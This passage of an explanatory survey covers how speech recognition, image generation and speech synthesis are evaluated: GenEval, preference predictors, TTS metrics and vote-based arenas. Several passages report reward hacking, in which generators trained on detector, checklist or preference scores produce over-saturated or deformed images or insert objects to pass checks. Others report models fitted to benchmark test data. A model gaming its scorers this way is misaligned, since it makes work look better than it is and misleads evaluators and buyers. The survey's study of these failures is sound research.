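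Recalling a specific number and writing "more than 1 amendments" are both harder to explain as habits. The second could still be a habit if the software that prepared VoxPopuli mishandled large numbers in the training transcripts too. Cohere's results on silenced numbers are the strongest sign that a model may have retained something about individual test items.

The new parliamentary recordings can't settle the question because they are years newer than VoxPopuli, which dates from 2021. If the parliament has changed its equipment since then, even a model trained only on the official training set might fail to recognize the new speeches as the same kind of material. A better control would be speeches from the same years as VoxPopuli that appear in neither its training set nor its test set.

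None of the probes can detect intent. A developer who includes the official training set and then keeps the best-scoring version of the model will tend to select these habits without meaning to. Appen considers choosing training data to resemble known tests a way of gaming a leaderboard, but a developer might choose the same data just to cover more kinds of speech. In July, Ayllon and colleagues, including all six people who later wrote the fuller study, wrote of "audio-level memorization". In the fuller study, Lebryk and colleagues say they don't yet know how the behavior arises in training and ask developers to disclose more about their data.

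### The "Benchmark fitting" tab

The Open ASR Leaderboard now has a "Benchmark fitting" tab that reports two of the measures for every model: how often it copies VoxPopuli's mistakes, and how well it switches spellings across the public datasets. The tab leaves out the test with silenced numbers. Lebryk and colleagues, including Eric Bezzam, who runs the leaderboard, wrote the article that announced the tab.

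The tab is most useful for comparing models that are close together in the main table. If one copies 30% of VoxPopuli's mistakes and the other 2%, a lead of a tenth of a point means little. A model with a low figure may still have adapted to the other test sets, such as the recordings of meetings and earnings calls, because the copying measure uses only VoxPopuli.

Hume has a commercial interest in how people test voice AI. It advises buyers to look at tests with private recordings, citing the leaderboard's private sets and Hume's RW-Voice-EQ Bench as examples. None of the eleven models in the study is Hume's, and the team has published its scripts and the models' unedited transcripts, so others can check the results. The developers of the six high-copying models don't appear to have replied publicly.

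Lebryk and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers separate training and test recordings by date or by speaker instead of dividing one pool at random. For VoxPopuli, the corrected transcripts from Artificial Analysis already offer a partial remedy. If the leaderboard scored models against them, copying one of the corrected mistakes would raise a model's error rate.

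## Text-to-image tests: checking whether the picture matches the prompt

A generated picture has no reference to compare it with, but a program can check some of what the prompt asks for. If the prompt asks for three clocks, the program can count them. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests details like these, which FID does not measure. Developers still report GenEval scores for new image generators, although the scores no longer match human judgment as well as they did.

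### GenEval: checking objects with a detector

GenEval has 553 prompts in six groups, all written from simple templates. The objects come from the 80 categories of COCO, the photo collection used to train GenEval's object detector. The last column shows the scores of IF-XL, the best generator in the original study.

| Group | Prompts | Example | IF-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 80 | a photo of a bench | 0.97 |
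| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a book and a laptop | 0.74 |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of three clocks | 0.66 |
| Color | 94 | a photo of a blue cow | 0.81 |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog right of a bench | 0.13 |
| Two colored objects | 100 | a photo of a red cup and a white bowl | 0.35 |

The detector, Mask2Former, draws a box and an outline around each object it finds and gives each detection a confidence score from 0 to 1. GenEval normally accepts detections above 0.3, but it requires 0.9 for counting because the detector reports too many boxes when a picture contains several objects of the same kind. To check a color, GenEval crops the picture to the object's box, paints the background gray and has CLIP choose the best match from ten colors.

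For position, the program compares the centers of the boxes. Object A counts as being to the right of object B only if

$$x_A > x_B + 0.1\,(w_A + w_B)$$

where x is the horizontal center of a box and w is its width. The margin stops two merged or overlapping objects from passing because of a difference of a few pixels.

Suppose a generator makes four images of "a dog right of a bench". In the first, the bench's box is 400 pixels wide with its center at 300, and the dog's is 200 pixels wide with its center at 700. The dog's center must be past 300 + 0.1 × (400 + 200) = 360, so the image passes. In the second, the boxes are the same size, but the dog sits in front of the bench with its center at 340, so the image fails. The third fails because the detector finds no bench, and the fourth passes. The prompt's score is therefore 0.5. GenEval averages the scores within each group and then takes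 the plain mean of the six groups, so this prompt determines 1/600 of the total.

An image passes only if every requested detail is right. Extra objects are allowed except in the counting group, so three books and two laptops satisfy "a book and a laptop". A dog with five legs also passes if the detector recognizes it as a dog.

Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images, two thirds of them generated and the rest found by searching a large image collection. GenEval's results matched the annotators' judgments 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between annotators. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, the figure for GenEval rose to 91%.

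### Better generators, same detector

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the human check with eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, giving 23,226 annotations. The table shows six of the generators. The last column shows results for prompts that a language model had first expanded.

| Generator | GenEval | People | People, expanded prompts |
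|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 95.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 96.7% |

GenEval's score for Gemini was 17.7 points too low. The error also varied between models, which changed their order. People ranked Gemini first, but its GenEval score was lower than those of Qwen-Image and Bagel. Researchers often claim progress based on gains of two or three points, which are far smaller than these errors.

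Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The detector stayed the same while the images changed, and it handles unusual viewpoints and artistic styles badly. The position rule can also mark a natural composition as wrong. If a suitcase is under a table, its box may lie almost entirely inside the table's box, so the centers are too close together to pass.

*EPIC* (2026) reports similar mistakes by GenEval. GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 images that GenEval had failed and rated 190 of them (83.7%) correct. The audit relied on another model, and it covered only failures, so it doesn't show how many incorrect images GenEval passes.

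Some of the gap between GenEval's scores and human ratings may have existed from the start. Kamath and colleagues found errors of about three points or less for the two oldest generators, but in the original study human raters gave IF-XL 0.72 and GenEval gave it 0.61. Even a perfect detector would be of little use now, because human raters gave all four generators that Kamath and colleagues class as state of the art between 94.8% and 96.7% when the prompts were expanded.

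Developers can also train a generator to raise its GenEval score. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports that this training raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 0.63 to 0.94, well above Gemini's, but its average on three automatic measures of image quality fell to 84% of the original level. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports a score of 0.95 and found that a penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented much of the loss in image quality.

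Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator on scores from a different object detector. The generator produced simpler scenes centered on the requested objects, often with distorted shapes or duplicated limbs. When they tested the detector on 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such faults, it gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Training on the detector's score therefore does little to prevent deformities.

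### GenEval 2: one question per detail

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten details. The prompts use 40 objects, half of them from outside COCO. They can specify colors, materials, patterns, actions such as chasing, and counts of up to seven. For example, "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five details: the number, the color, the pigs, the jumping and the sheep.

A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, replaces the detector. It answers one question about each detail, and the scoring method, called Soft-TIFA, uses the probability $p_i$ that it gives to the correct answer. For a prompt with N details, the image's score is the geometric mean:

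$$\text{Score} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N\right)^{1/N}$$

Suppose an image shows four pigs instead of three, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 for the number and 0.95 for each of the other details. The geometric mean gives a score of 0.61, which penalizes the error more than the ordinary average of 0.78, but a person applying the strict rule would give the image zero. A Soft-TIFA score is therefore not the share of correct images. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 on this measure, while people judged 31.0% of its images completely correct.

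The best human-judged result came from Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, which got 85.3% of individual details right but every detail right in only 35.8% of images. If errors were independent, 85.3% accuracy would produce about 38% fully correct images, so the low score comes mostly from requiring every detail in an image to be correct.

When Kamath and colleagues compared correct images with incorrect ones, Soft-TIFA gave the correct image a higher score 94.5% of the time. VQAScore, the method in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), did so 92.4% of the time with the same vision-language model. VQAScore uses a single question, whether the image shows the whole prompt, and takes the model's probability of "Yes" as the score.

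Drift can affect this approach too. VQAScore agreed less well with people on images from generators newer than its judge model. Soft-TIFA's agreement fell less, perhaps because short questions about single details are easier to answer, but Kamath and colleagues warn that Soft-TIFA may drift over a longer period. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) already uses GenEval 2 as a training reward.

### Longer checklists

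A language model can write questions for prompts that don't follow a template. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) uses real users' prompts, averaging about 430 words, and turns each into about 30 yes/no questions. Some questions depend on others, so if the picture has no dog, the judge model doesn't have to decide whether the dog's collar is red. The score is the share of applicable questions answered yes.

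Such checklists can cover style, lighting and almost anything else in a prompt, but they mainly test whether the requested things are present. A picture can score well without looking good, and adding things the prompt didn't ask for often doesn't lower its score.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on this score alone. The trained version produced washed-out images and sometimes dropped the requested style. Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as judge, preferred it to the original only 36.6% of the time. The researchers work at Arena Intelligence, which runs a leaderboard based on people's votes.

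Adding a reward for human preferences raised the win rate to 58.9%, but the generator then inserted objects that made the answers easier to see. One prompt asked for toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues added questions about unwanted content for prompts that called for strict adherence, which raised the win rate to 64.2%. After further changes, the final version's rating in blind human votes was 69 points above the original's, so human voters preferred it too, not just the judge model.

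### Predicting people's choices

Preference predictors such as ImageReward, PickScore and HPS learn from people's choices between images made from the same prompt. They give each image a score r, fitted so that the difference in scores predicts the choice:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. People judge pictures on beauty, realism and agreement with the prompt, so a predictor can do fairly well by giving attractive pictures high scores without checking whether they match the prompt.

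Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested this by giving predictors one picture with two captions, only one of them correct. Because both captions go with the same picture, a predictor can't choose between them by how good the picture looks. The table shows accuracy on three of these tests and on predicting which of two images people preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

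| Model | Preferred image | Who did what to whom | Positions | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6% | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% |

The older predictors scored close to chance on these three tests, although ImageReward was 96.1% accurate at rejecting captions with something added. HPSv3, the successor introduced in *HPSv3* (2025), did much better but still scored below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an ordinary vision-language model. Su and colleagues say HPSv3 was built on that model and lost some of the model's ability during preference training. However, *HPSv3++* (2026) names the older Qwen2-VL-7B as the base, so the table may exaggerate the loss. When Su and colleagues trained another Qwen model on preferences,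 it also became worse at understanding pictures.

Generators trained on these predictors drift toward whatever the predictors score highly. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) found that HPSv2 scores kept rising after about 160 training steps while the images became severely over-saturated. In Su and colleagues' tests, a generator trained on HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on black when prompted for a flat logo on a white background. HPSv2 also did little better than guessing when Hong and colleagues tested it on pairs of clean and deformed images, scoring the clean one higher in 108 of 202 pairs.

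More votes don't remove the problem. Ban and colleagues trained a predictor on about five million votes and used it to further train Ideogram 4, one of the best open generators. The only other reward was for accurate text in the image. Gemini picked the resulting model's images over the original's 26.6% of the time.

HPSv3++ addresses a different weakness, which is that older predictors learned from older generators' images. It adds 212,000 comparisons of images from Qwen-Image, judged separately for beauty and agreement with the prompt. Its accuracy on HPSv3's test data is 86.7%, 9.8 points higher than HPSv3's. On the new data, it reaches 79.1% for beauty and 88.1% for agreement with the prompt. These two figures are probably too high, because the developers removed human choices that both HPSv3 and another model disagreed with, which presumably left fewer difficult cases in the test.

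### Scores of the leading models

*LLaDA-Image* (2026) still reports GenEval scores for comparison with earlier work, but warns that GenEval rankings can differ greatly from human preferences. The next table compares GenEval, using scores from *Mage-Flow* (2026), with three newer evaluations. For *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated how well images matched their prompts. *BizGenEval* (2026) tests commercial graphics, and *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) uses 801 prompts selected for their difficulty.

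| Model | GenEval | Human rating, 1–10 | BizGenEval, hard set | GenOlympiad, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | – | 8.96 | – | 10.2 |
| Nano Banana 2 | – | 8.76 | 68.5 | 12.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.83 | 8.65 | 76.7 | 23.9 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | – | 7.64 | 35.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.84 | 5.48 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.87 | 3.04 | 2.8 | – |

The three models with GenEval scores rank in the opposite order in the human ratings and on BizGenEval. The newer tests also rank different models first. GPT Image 2 has the highest human rating, but it scores less than half as high as Nano Banana Pro on GenOlympiad.

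In one GenOlympiad task, the generator must draw 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. A vision-language model draws a box around each die and checks the boxes, and ordinary code then counts the dice and adds up their values. An image passes the strict test only if it meets every requirement. When the vision-language model can't place the boxes reliably, GenOlympiad drops the task, so each generator's score covers a slightly different set of prompts.

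GPT-Image-2.5, a newer OpenAI model, scored 14.9. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, the score rose to 33.0, and on prompts that require a calculation it rose from 6.5 to 55.8. The language model can work out which numbers the dice should show, so the generator only has to draw them. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that writes code to draw the picture, scored 40.5, but its pictures were less attractive.

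### Text, facts, variety and editing

GenEval's detector doesn't recognize text, so developers test text rendering separately. LongText-Bench measures how accurately a generator reproduces long passages in English and Chinese. According to *Mage-Flow*, Nano Banana Pro scored slightly higher than FLUX.2-dev in English (0.981 vs. 0.963) and much higher in Chinese (0.949 vs. 0.757).

A picture can also follow its prompt and still be factually wrong, for example by mislabeling the parts of a cell. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) tests illustrations for the natural sciences. GPT Image 2 ranked first on following instructions (0.664) but fourth on semantic precision (0.703), where Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro ranked first (0.747).

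GenEval doesn't measure variety. Four identical correct images score as well as four different ones, and *Flow-GRPO* found that training on PickScore without a penalty for drift made a generator's images less diverse. GenEval also doesn't test editing, since its prompts don't include a picture to change. An editing test would have to check that the generator made the requested change and left the rest of the picture alone.

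## Synthetic speech: machine listeners and human listeners

A program can check most of the words in synthetic speech, but naturalness is harder to score. Developers report automatic scores, listeners' ratings and rankings on leaderboards based on votes, and these results often conflict.

### Seed-TTS-eval

Seed-TTS-eval is a common automatic test of voice cloning. A model receives a short recording of a speaker and has to say a new sentence in that voice. The Seed-TTS developers published the test in 2024, and it was still in use in November 2026, when *RSE-TTS* (2026) reported results on its 1,088 English items.

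In the official scoring described in *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026), Whisper Large v3 transcribes the output, and the word error rate is calculated from that transcript. WavLM, a network trained to tell speakers apart, converts the output and a sample of the speaker's voice into two vectors, and the cosine similarity of the vectors is the speaker similarity.

Suppose the text is "I asked for the red folder, not the blue one", and Whisper transcribes all ten words correctly, so the WER is 0%. Real voice features contain many numbers, but suppose the sample's are just (0.60, 0.80) and the output's are (0.96, 0.28), both scaled to length 1. The speaker similarity is 0.60 × 0.96 + 0.80 × 0.28 = 0.80, which would be an excellent score.

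If the voice had stressed "folder" and "one" instead of "red" and "blue", read the sentence in a monotone, or paused for a second after "the", Whisper would probably have written the same ten words, and the similarity score might hardly have changed. The transcript also misses some mispronunciations, such as stress on the wrong syllable of "record", because the spelling is the same either way. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) has listeners mark faults in single words, in phrasing and emphasis, and in emotion and speaker character. Seed-TTS-eval has no score for phrasing and emphasis.

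The next table gives English results that Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* for their own model and its rivals. ERes2Net is another network for recognizing speakers.

| Source of the speech | WER | Similarity, WavLM | Similarity, ERes2Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2.14% | 0.734 | 0.742 |
| LongCat-AudioDiT-3.5B | 1.50% | 0.786 | 0.771 |
| Dots.TTS-2B | 1.30% | 0.771 | 0.792 |
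| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 1.54% | 0.762 | 0.815 |
| VoxCPM2 | 1.84% | 0.753 | 0.725 |
| CosyVoice3-1.5B | 2.21% | 0.720 | 0.789 |

Four of the five models score better than real people on both WER and WavLM similarity. Whisper also makes errors when transcribing real speakers, and presumably makes fewer on clear, even reading. A person's voice varies a little between recordings, while a cloning system can copy the sample's tone and background. Once a model passes the human scores, further gains are no longer evidence that it sounds more like a person. The ranking also depends on the similarity network. LongCat drops from first to fourth when ERes2Net replaces WavLM.

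Xiang and colleagues found that lowering the word error rate (WER) consistently made their model's speech less natural and expressive, so they stopped short of the lowest rate they could reach. They still trained the model with rewards for recognizer accuracy, speaker similarity and DNSMOS, a program that predicts listeners' quality ratings. The leading DNSMOS scores they report are therefore weak evidence of quality.

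Tests on short, plain sentences miss other failures. Xiang and colleagues also tested items such as "$4.8M" and "V3.2.1", which a system has to work out how to say. LongCat read 7.4% of the English items correctly, compared with 65.7% for Qwen-Audio. Dots.TTS has the lowest WER in the table above, but its WER was 29% on English passages lasting about two minutes. These gaps are too large to dismiss, even though a developer designed the tests for its own model's launch.

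### Ratings from 1 to 5

The traditional alternative is the mean opinion score (MOS). Listeners rate each clip from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the score is the average. Ratings of 5, 4, 4, 3 and 4 give a MOS of 4.0.

Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale, whatever they are hearing. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) measured this effect in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*. They started with an older test in which listeners had rated 187 sources of speech, mostly synthesis systems from more than a decade of research. They then ran four new tests with 200 listeners, using clips from the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 of those sources.

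In the original test, none of the top 11 systems received a rating of 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s. One system's MOS fell by 1.28 points, although its recordings were the same. Each system had at least 300 ratings in both tests, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large. The order of the 11 also changed, with a rank correlation of only 0.31 between their old and new scores. However, the narrower test was better at separating good systems, with 25 significant differences among the 11, compared with two in the original.

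MOS values from separate papers therefore can't go in one table. Cooper and Yamagishi give the example of Tacotron 2, which scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The listeners, sentences and training data all differed, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from being compared with better systems.

Even real speech has no fixed score. In a test of 20 open systems, *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025) found a MOS of 3.70 for real recordings and 3.41 for the best system. Seven of the 20 had reportedly matched or beaten real speech in their developers' earlier tests. Results also depend on what listeners are asked. When they compared clips directly with real ones on a scale from −3 to 3, the system Vevo averaged 0.08 above real speech, with a margin of error of 0.18, so they heard no clear difference.

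### Which automatic scores agree with listeners

Minixhofer and colleagues ran that test to find out which automatic metrics predict listeners' ratings. The systems dated from 2022 to 2024, and all cloned the same voices and read the same texts, taken from clean audiobooks, noisy audiobooks, YouTube videos, and children talking to a virtual tutor. Two hundred native English speakers gave 11,846 ratings, covering MOS, direct comparison with real speech, and likeness to the speaker.

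The table shows rank correlations with MOS across the 20 systems. The last column averages the correlations with all three kinds of rating. The sign of WER is reversed so a positive number always means agreement.

| Metric | Clean | Noisy | YouTube | Children | Average, all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTSDS2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Speaker similarity (X-Vector) | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
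| SQUIM, predicted MOS | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| DNSMOS, predicted quality | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| WER | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| UTMOSv2, predicted MOS | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

With 20 systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. WER barely gets there once.

TTSDS2, the researchers' own metric, applies the idea behind FID to features such as pitch, speaking rate and speaker identity. For each feature it measures the distance W to real speech and to the nearest of several kinds of noise:

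$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \frac{W_{\text{noise}}}{W_{\text{real}} + W_{\text{noise}}}$$

A feature whose distance is 2 from real speech and 18 from noise scores 90. TTSDS2 averages the feature scores within four groups (general likeness, speaker, prosody and intelligibility) and then averages the group scores. Like FID, it can't score a single clip, and it can fail to detect that a system skipped part of the text. Minixhofer and colleagues say it can't replace listening tests.

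Newer systems are harder to tell apart. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Iterate to Differentiate*, tested 11 of them on Chinese speech, collected 11,752 annotation records, and compared each metric with the rating it is meant to predict. Speaker similarity had a rank correlation of 0.68 with listeners' judgments of the speaker, and character accuracy had a correlation of 0.51 with their judgments of the content. Two predictors of naturalness, UTMOSv2 and DNSMOS, had correlations of only 0.12 and 0.09. Apart from one weak system, the systems' scores were so close that errors in the metrics could determine their ranking.

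Shen and colleagues tried to widen the gaps by feeding each system's output back to it as the voice sample ten times, so that flaws built up. Averaging over the ten rounds raised UTMOSv2's correlation to 0.46. That is still too low to rule out chance with 11 systems, and the method didn't help speaker similarity or character accuracy.

Some quality predictors seem to give higher scores to a particular kind of voice. In *Is Natural Always Appropriate?* (2026), UTMOS and DNSMOS scores correlated negatively (−0.41 or below) with listeners' ratings of how appropriate acted and spontaneous speech was for its purpose. The study suggests that the predictors penalize hesitations and big changes in delivery. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) found that synthetic voices outscored real ones on DNSMOS and several other metrics, and recommends always reporting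 the score of real speech alongside the models' scores.

A buyer who relied on automatic scores to choose between two ElevenLabs models could pick the one that human listeners liked less. On Seed-TTS-eval, *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports that Flash v2.5 had a lower WER than v3 (0.86% against 1.26%), a higher predicted MOS and a slightly higher speaker similarity. Human listeners preferred v3. The comparison used a different recognizer and similarity network from the official ones, so its figures also aren't comparable with those in the first table, even though the test has the same name.

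### The Artificial Analysis speech arena

Artificial Analysis runs a vote-based leaderboard for synthetic speech. Its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes two arenas. In the Provider Voice Arena, each model uses voices that its own developer offers, in American and British English. In the Controlled Voice Arena, all models clone the same recordings, so a pleasant stock voice gives no advantage. This arena covers English, Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Japanese, Hindi, Mandarin, Arabic and Vietnamese.

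In each blind vote, people hear two clips of the same text at matched volume and can't declare a tie. The texts cover customer service, entertainment, knowledge sharing and assistants, and some include codes or strings of numbers. The methodology doesn't specify how long the texts are. On the public voting page, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena*, visitors must listen to at least three seconds of each clip, or only seven or eight words at an ordinary speaking rate, so they can vote before any drift in the voice becomes noticeable. However, most of the published ratings come from a paid panel of native speakers.

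These are selected rows from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* for provider voices in early August 2026, when it listed 92 models. The range shows which ranks are plausible given the number of votes.

| Rank | Model | Rating | Range | Price per million characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simba 3.2 | 1,229 | 1–2 | $10.00 |
| 2 | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | 1,227 | 1–3 | $27.60 |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 1,212 | 3–5 | $18.30 |
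| 4 | Luna TTS | 1,205 | 3–8 | $80.00 |
| 5 | Sonic 3.5 | 1,202 | 3–9 | $49.00 |
| 10 | Eleven v3 | 1,173 | 10–11 | $100.00 |
| 35 | Flash v2.5 | 1,081 | 30–37 | $50.00 |
| 48 | Kokoro 82M v1.0 | 1,055 | 40–53 | $0.70 |
| 49 | Octave 2 | 1,052 | 41–58 | $87.50 |

The ratings imply that voters would choose Simba over fifth-placed Sonic about 54% of the time, and over Kokoro, which costs a fourteenth as much as Simba, about 73% of the time. They would choose Eleven v3 over Flash v2.5 about 63% of the time, which agrees with the listening tests in *Voxtral TTS* but not with the automatic scores.

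The top-ranked model changes quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked Fun-Realtime-TTS first in June, and Qwen-Audio was ahead on July 16. Its successor, Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS, later led the Controlled Voice Arena with a rating of 1,177, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一*. Artificial Analysis calculates the two arenas' ratings separately, so the lower rating doesn't show that the successor is worse than the older model, which had 1,227.

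A vote for the better-sounding clip may not reveal a misread drug name or address, so Artificial Analysis runs a separate pronunciation test. Reviewers check marked words in a fixed set of sentences, such as "wound" in a sentence about a bandage. In September 2026, Hugging Face launched the *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026) for open and multilingual models.

### RW-Voice-EQ Bench

RW-Voice-EQ Bench, which Hume AI published in July 2026, splits listeners' judgments into seven dimensions. Ayllon and colleagues tested 31 configurations of speech systems on 496 prompts, generating three clips per prompt. At least three people rated each clip without knowing which system had made it, and the final benchmark contains 785,679 ratings. Depending on the task, listeners might judge whether a voice sounds sarcastic or whether two clips come from the same speaker.

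| Dimension | Leader | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Acting and fit to a role | Gemini 3.1 Flash | 3.97 |
| Expressiveness | Gemini 3.1 Flash | 3.64 |
| Reading codes, data and drug names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.89 |
| Keeping the same voice under stress | Fish Audio S2 and Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | 3.53 |
| Switching languages and pronouncing words in context | Inworld TTS-1 Max | 3.55 |
| Staying stable over long passages | Kokoro 82M | 3.54 |
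| Clean sound | Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | 3.37 |

No system made the top five in all seven dimensions. Kokoro, which is 48th in the arena, comes first on long passages, although its lead over Sonic 3.5 is only 0.01. For someone producing hours of narration, that result may be more useful than the arena's ranking. Doing well on one dimension can also make it harder to do well on another. A system whose screams and whispers barely differ from its normal speech can more easily keep the same voice, so a high identity score needs checking against expressiveness.

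Ayllon and colleagues also asked seven audio language models to rate the speech. The models agreed most with people when there was a known answer to check, such as whether a voice had read the right number. On expression, their average correlation with listeners was 0.47, but it fell to 0.25 without the tasks in which the wording or an instruction revealed the intended emotion. They were especially bad at judging whether a voice still belonged to the same speaker.

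Hume, which sells voice models, recruited the raters through its own platform. The benchmark ranks 31 configurations of competitors' models but not Hume's own Octave models. Hume also chose the dimensions, several of which concern emotional expression, a specialty of its products.

Google has already used the benchmark in marketing. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* that Google's new Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS took first and second place in September 2026. Alan Cowen, who founded Hume and now works at Google, co-wrote the company's announcement. The July paper deliberately gives no overall TTS score, so a buyer would need to know which dimensions those two places refer to.

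## Arenas: ranking images and video by human votes

Two companies, Arena and Artificial Analysis, run the best-known arenas for images and video, where people choose between two outputs without knowing which models made them. Arena, called LMArena until early 2026, grew out of a chatbot ranking at the University of California, Berkeley. Artificial Analysis also runs a similar arena for speech. Both companies report Elo scores, named after the chess rating system, but they collect votes from different people on different prompts.

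### Who asks and who votes

Visitors to Arena type their own prompts, see two anonymous results and vote for one or declare a tie, so the ranking depends on what they choose to ask for. For a while this setup was awkward for video, and LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) sent people to a Discord chat server to generate clips and vote on them. Settings also vary between rows on the image board that Arena (2026) published on November 29, which has entries such as "GPT-Image-2 (Medium)" and "Seedream 4.0 (2K)", so each rating applies to a model at a particular quality level or resolution.

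When Artificial Analysis launched its image leaderboard in 2024, it also based the ratings on public votes, using more than 45,000 from site visitors. It now counts only votes from private evaluators it has screened. Anyone can still vote in the video arena, but public votes don't affect the ratings.

It also controls the prompts and settings, which Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* and Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describe.

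| | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | English, refreshed monthly | 1,000 with sound, 500 silent, refreshed regularly |
| Resolution | 1024 × 1024 | Up to 1080p, never enlarged |
| Length | – | 10 seconds, or the model's maximum |
| Sound | – | Same loudness for every clip; silent clips have separate ratings |
| Random seed | 42 | 42, where the model allows it |
| Viewing before a vote | A minimum time | At least 8 seconds of each clip |

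The video prompts cover ten uses, such as advertising and architecture, and ten capabilities, such as physics and camera control. The arena draws evenly from every combination, which stops one popular kind of request from dominating the result. It also gives architectural flythroughs as much weight as social media clips, regardless of how often people make each. Artificial Analysis bases the list of capabilities partly on its work with leading developers, who therefore have some influence on what the test covers.

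Evaluators watch both videos at full size and switch between them. They get short hints about what to look for and are asked to wear headphones for clips with sound. About one comparison in five is a check with an obvious answer. If an evaluator fails these checks, Artificial Analysis discards all votes from that session.

Including sound can change which model ranks first. In June 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 were tied at 1,211 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. On the leaderboard without audio, HappyHorse led by 84 points, which corresponds to winning about 62% of votes between the two.

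### From votes to ratings

Both boards' ratings can be read with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each model a strength R and predicts how often A will beat B:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

With a 50-point lead, the exponent is −50/400 = −0.125, and 10 to that power is 0.75. The probability that a voter picks the higher-rated model is therefore 1/1.75, or 57%. It is 64% for a 100-point lead and 51.4% for a 10-point lead.

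Artificial Analysis fits all the votes at once, choosing the ratings that make the observed results most likely. The order of the votes therefore doesn't matter, unlike in chess, where ratings change after every game. Not every pair of models has to be compared directly. If A beats B 57% of the time and B beats C 57% of the time, the method puts A about 100 points above C and predicts that A would win 64% of the votes between them.

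That prediction assumes a single number is enough to describe each model. If A is better at photographs and B is better at posters, their relative rating depends on how many of the prompts ask for posters, and more votes won't settle which model is better in general.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Artificial Analysis sets the image model FLUX.2 [dev] at 1,000, but it could have picked any other number. On Arena's image page, the best open model, Qwen-Image-2.1, is about 200 points behind the leader's 1,422, so it would win only about 24% of votes against the leader. The page nevertheless describes it as having 86% of the leader's score, which makes it sound like a close second.

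An arena needs about 9,500 direct comparisons between two models that are 10 points apart to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The better model should win about 514 of 1,000 comparisons, but luck can easily move that count by 30 either way. At about 4,600 comparisons, the expected lead is as large as the 95% margin of error, but the test would still miss the difference half the time. For a 50-point gap, fewer than 400 comparisons give the same 80% chance of detection.

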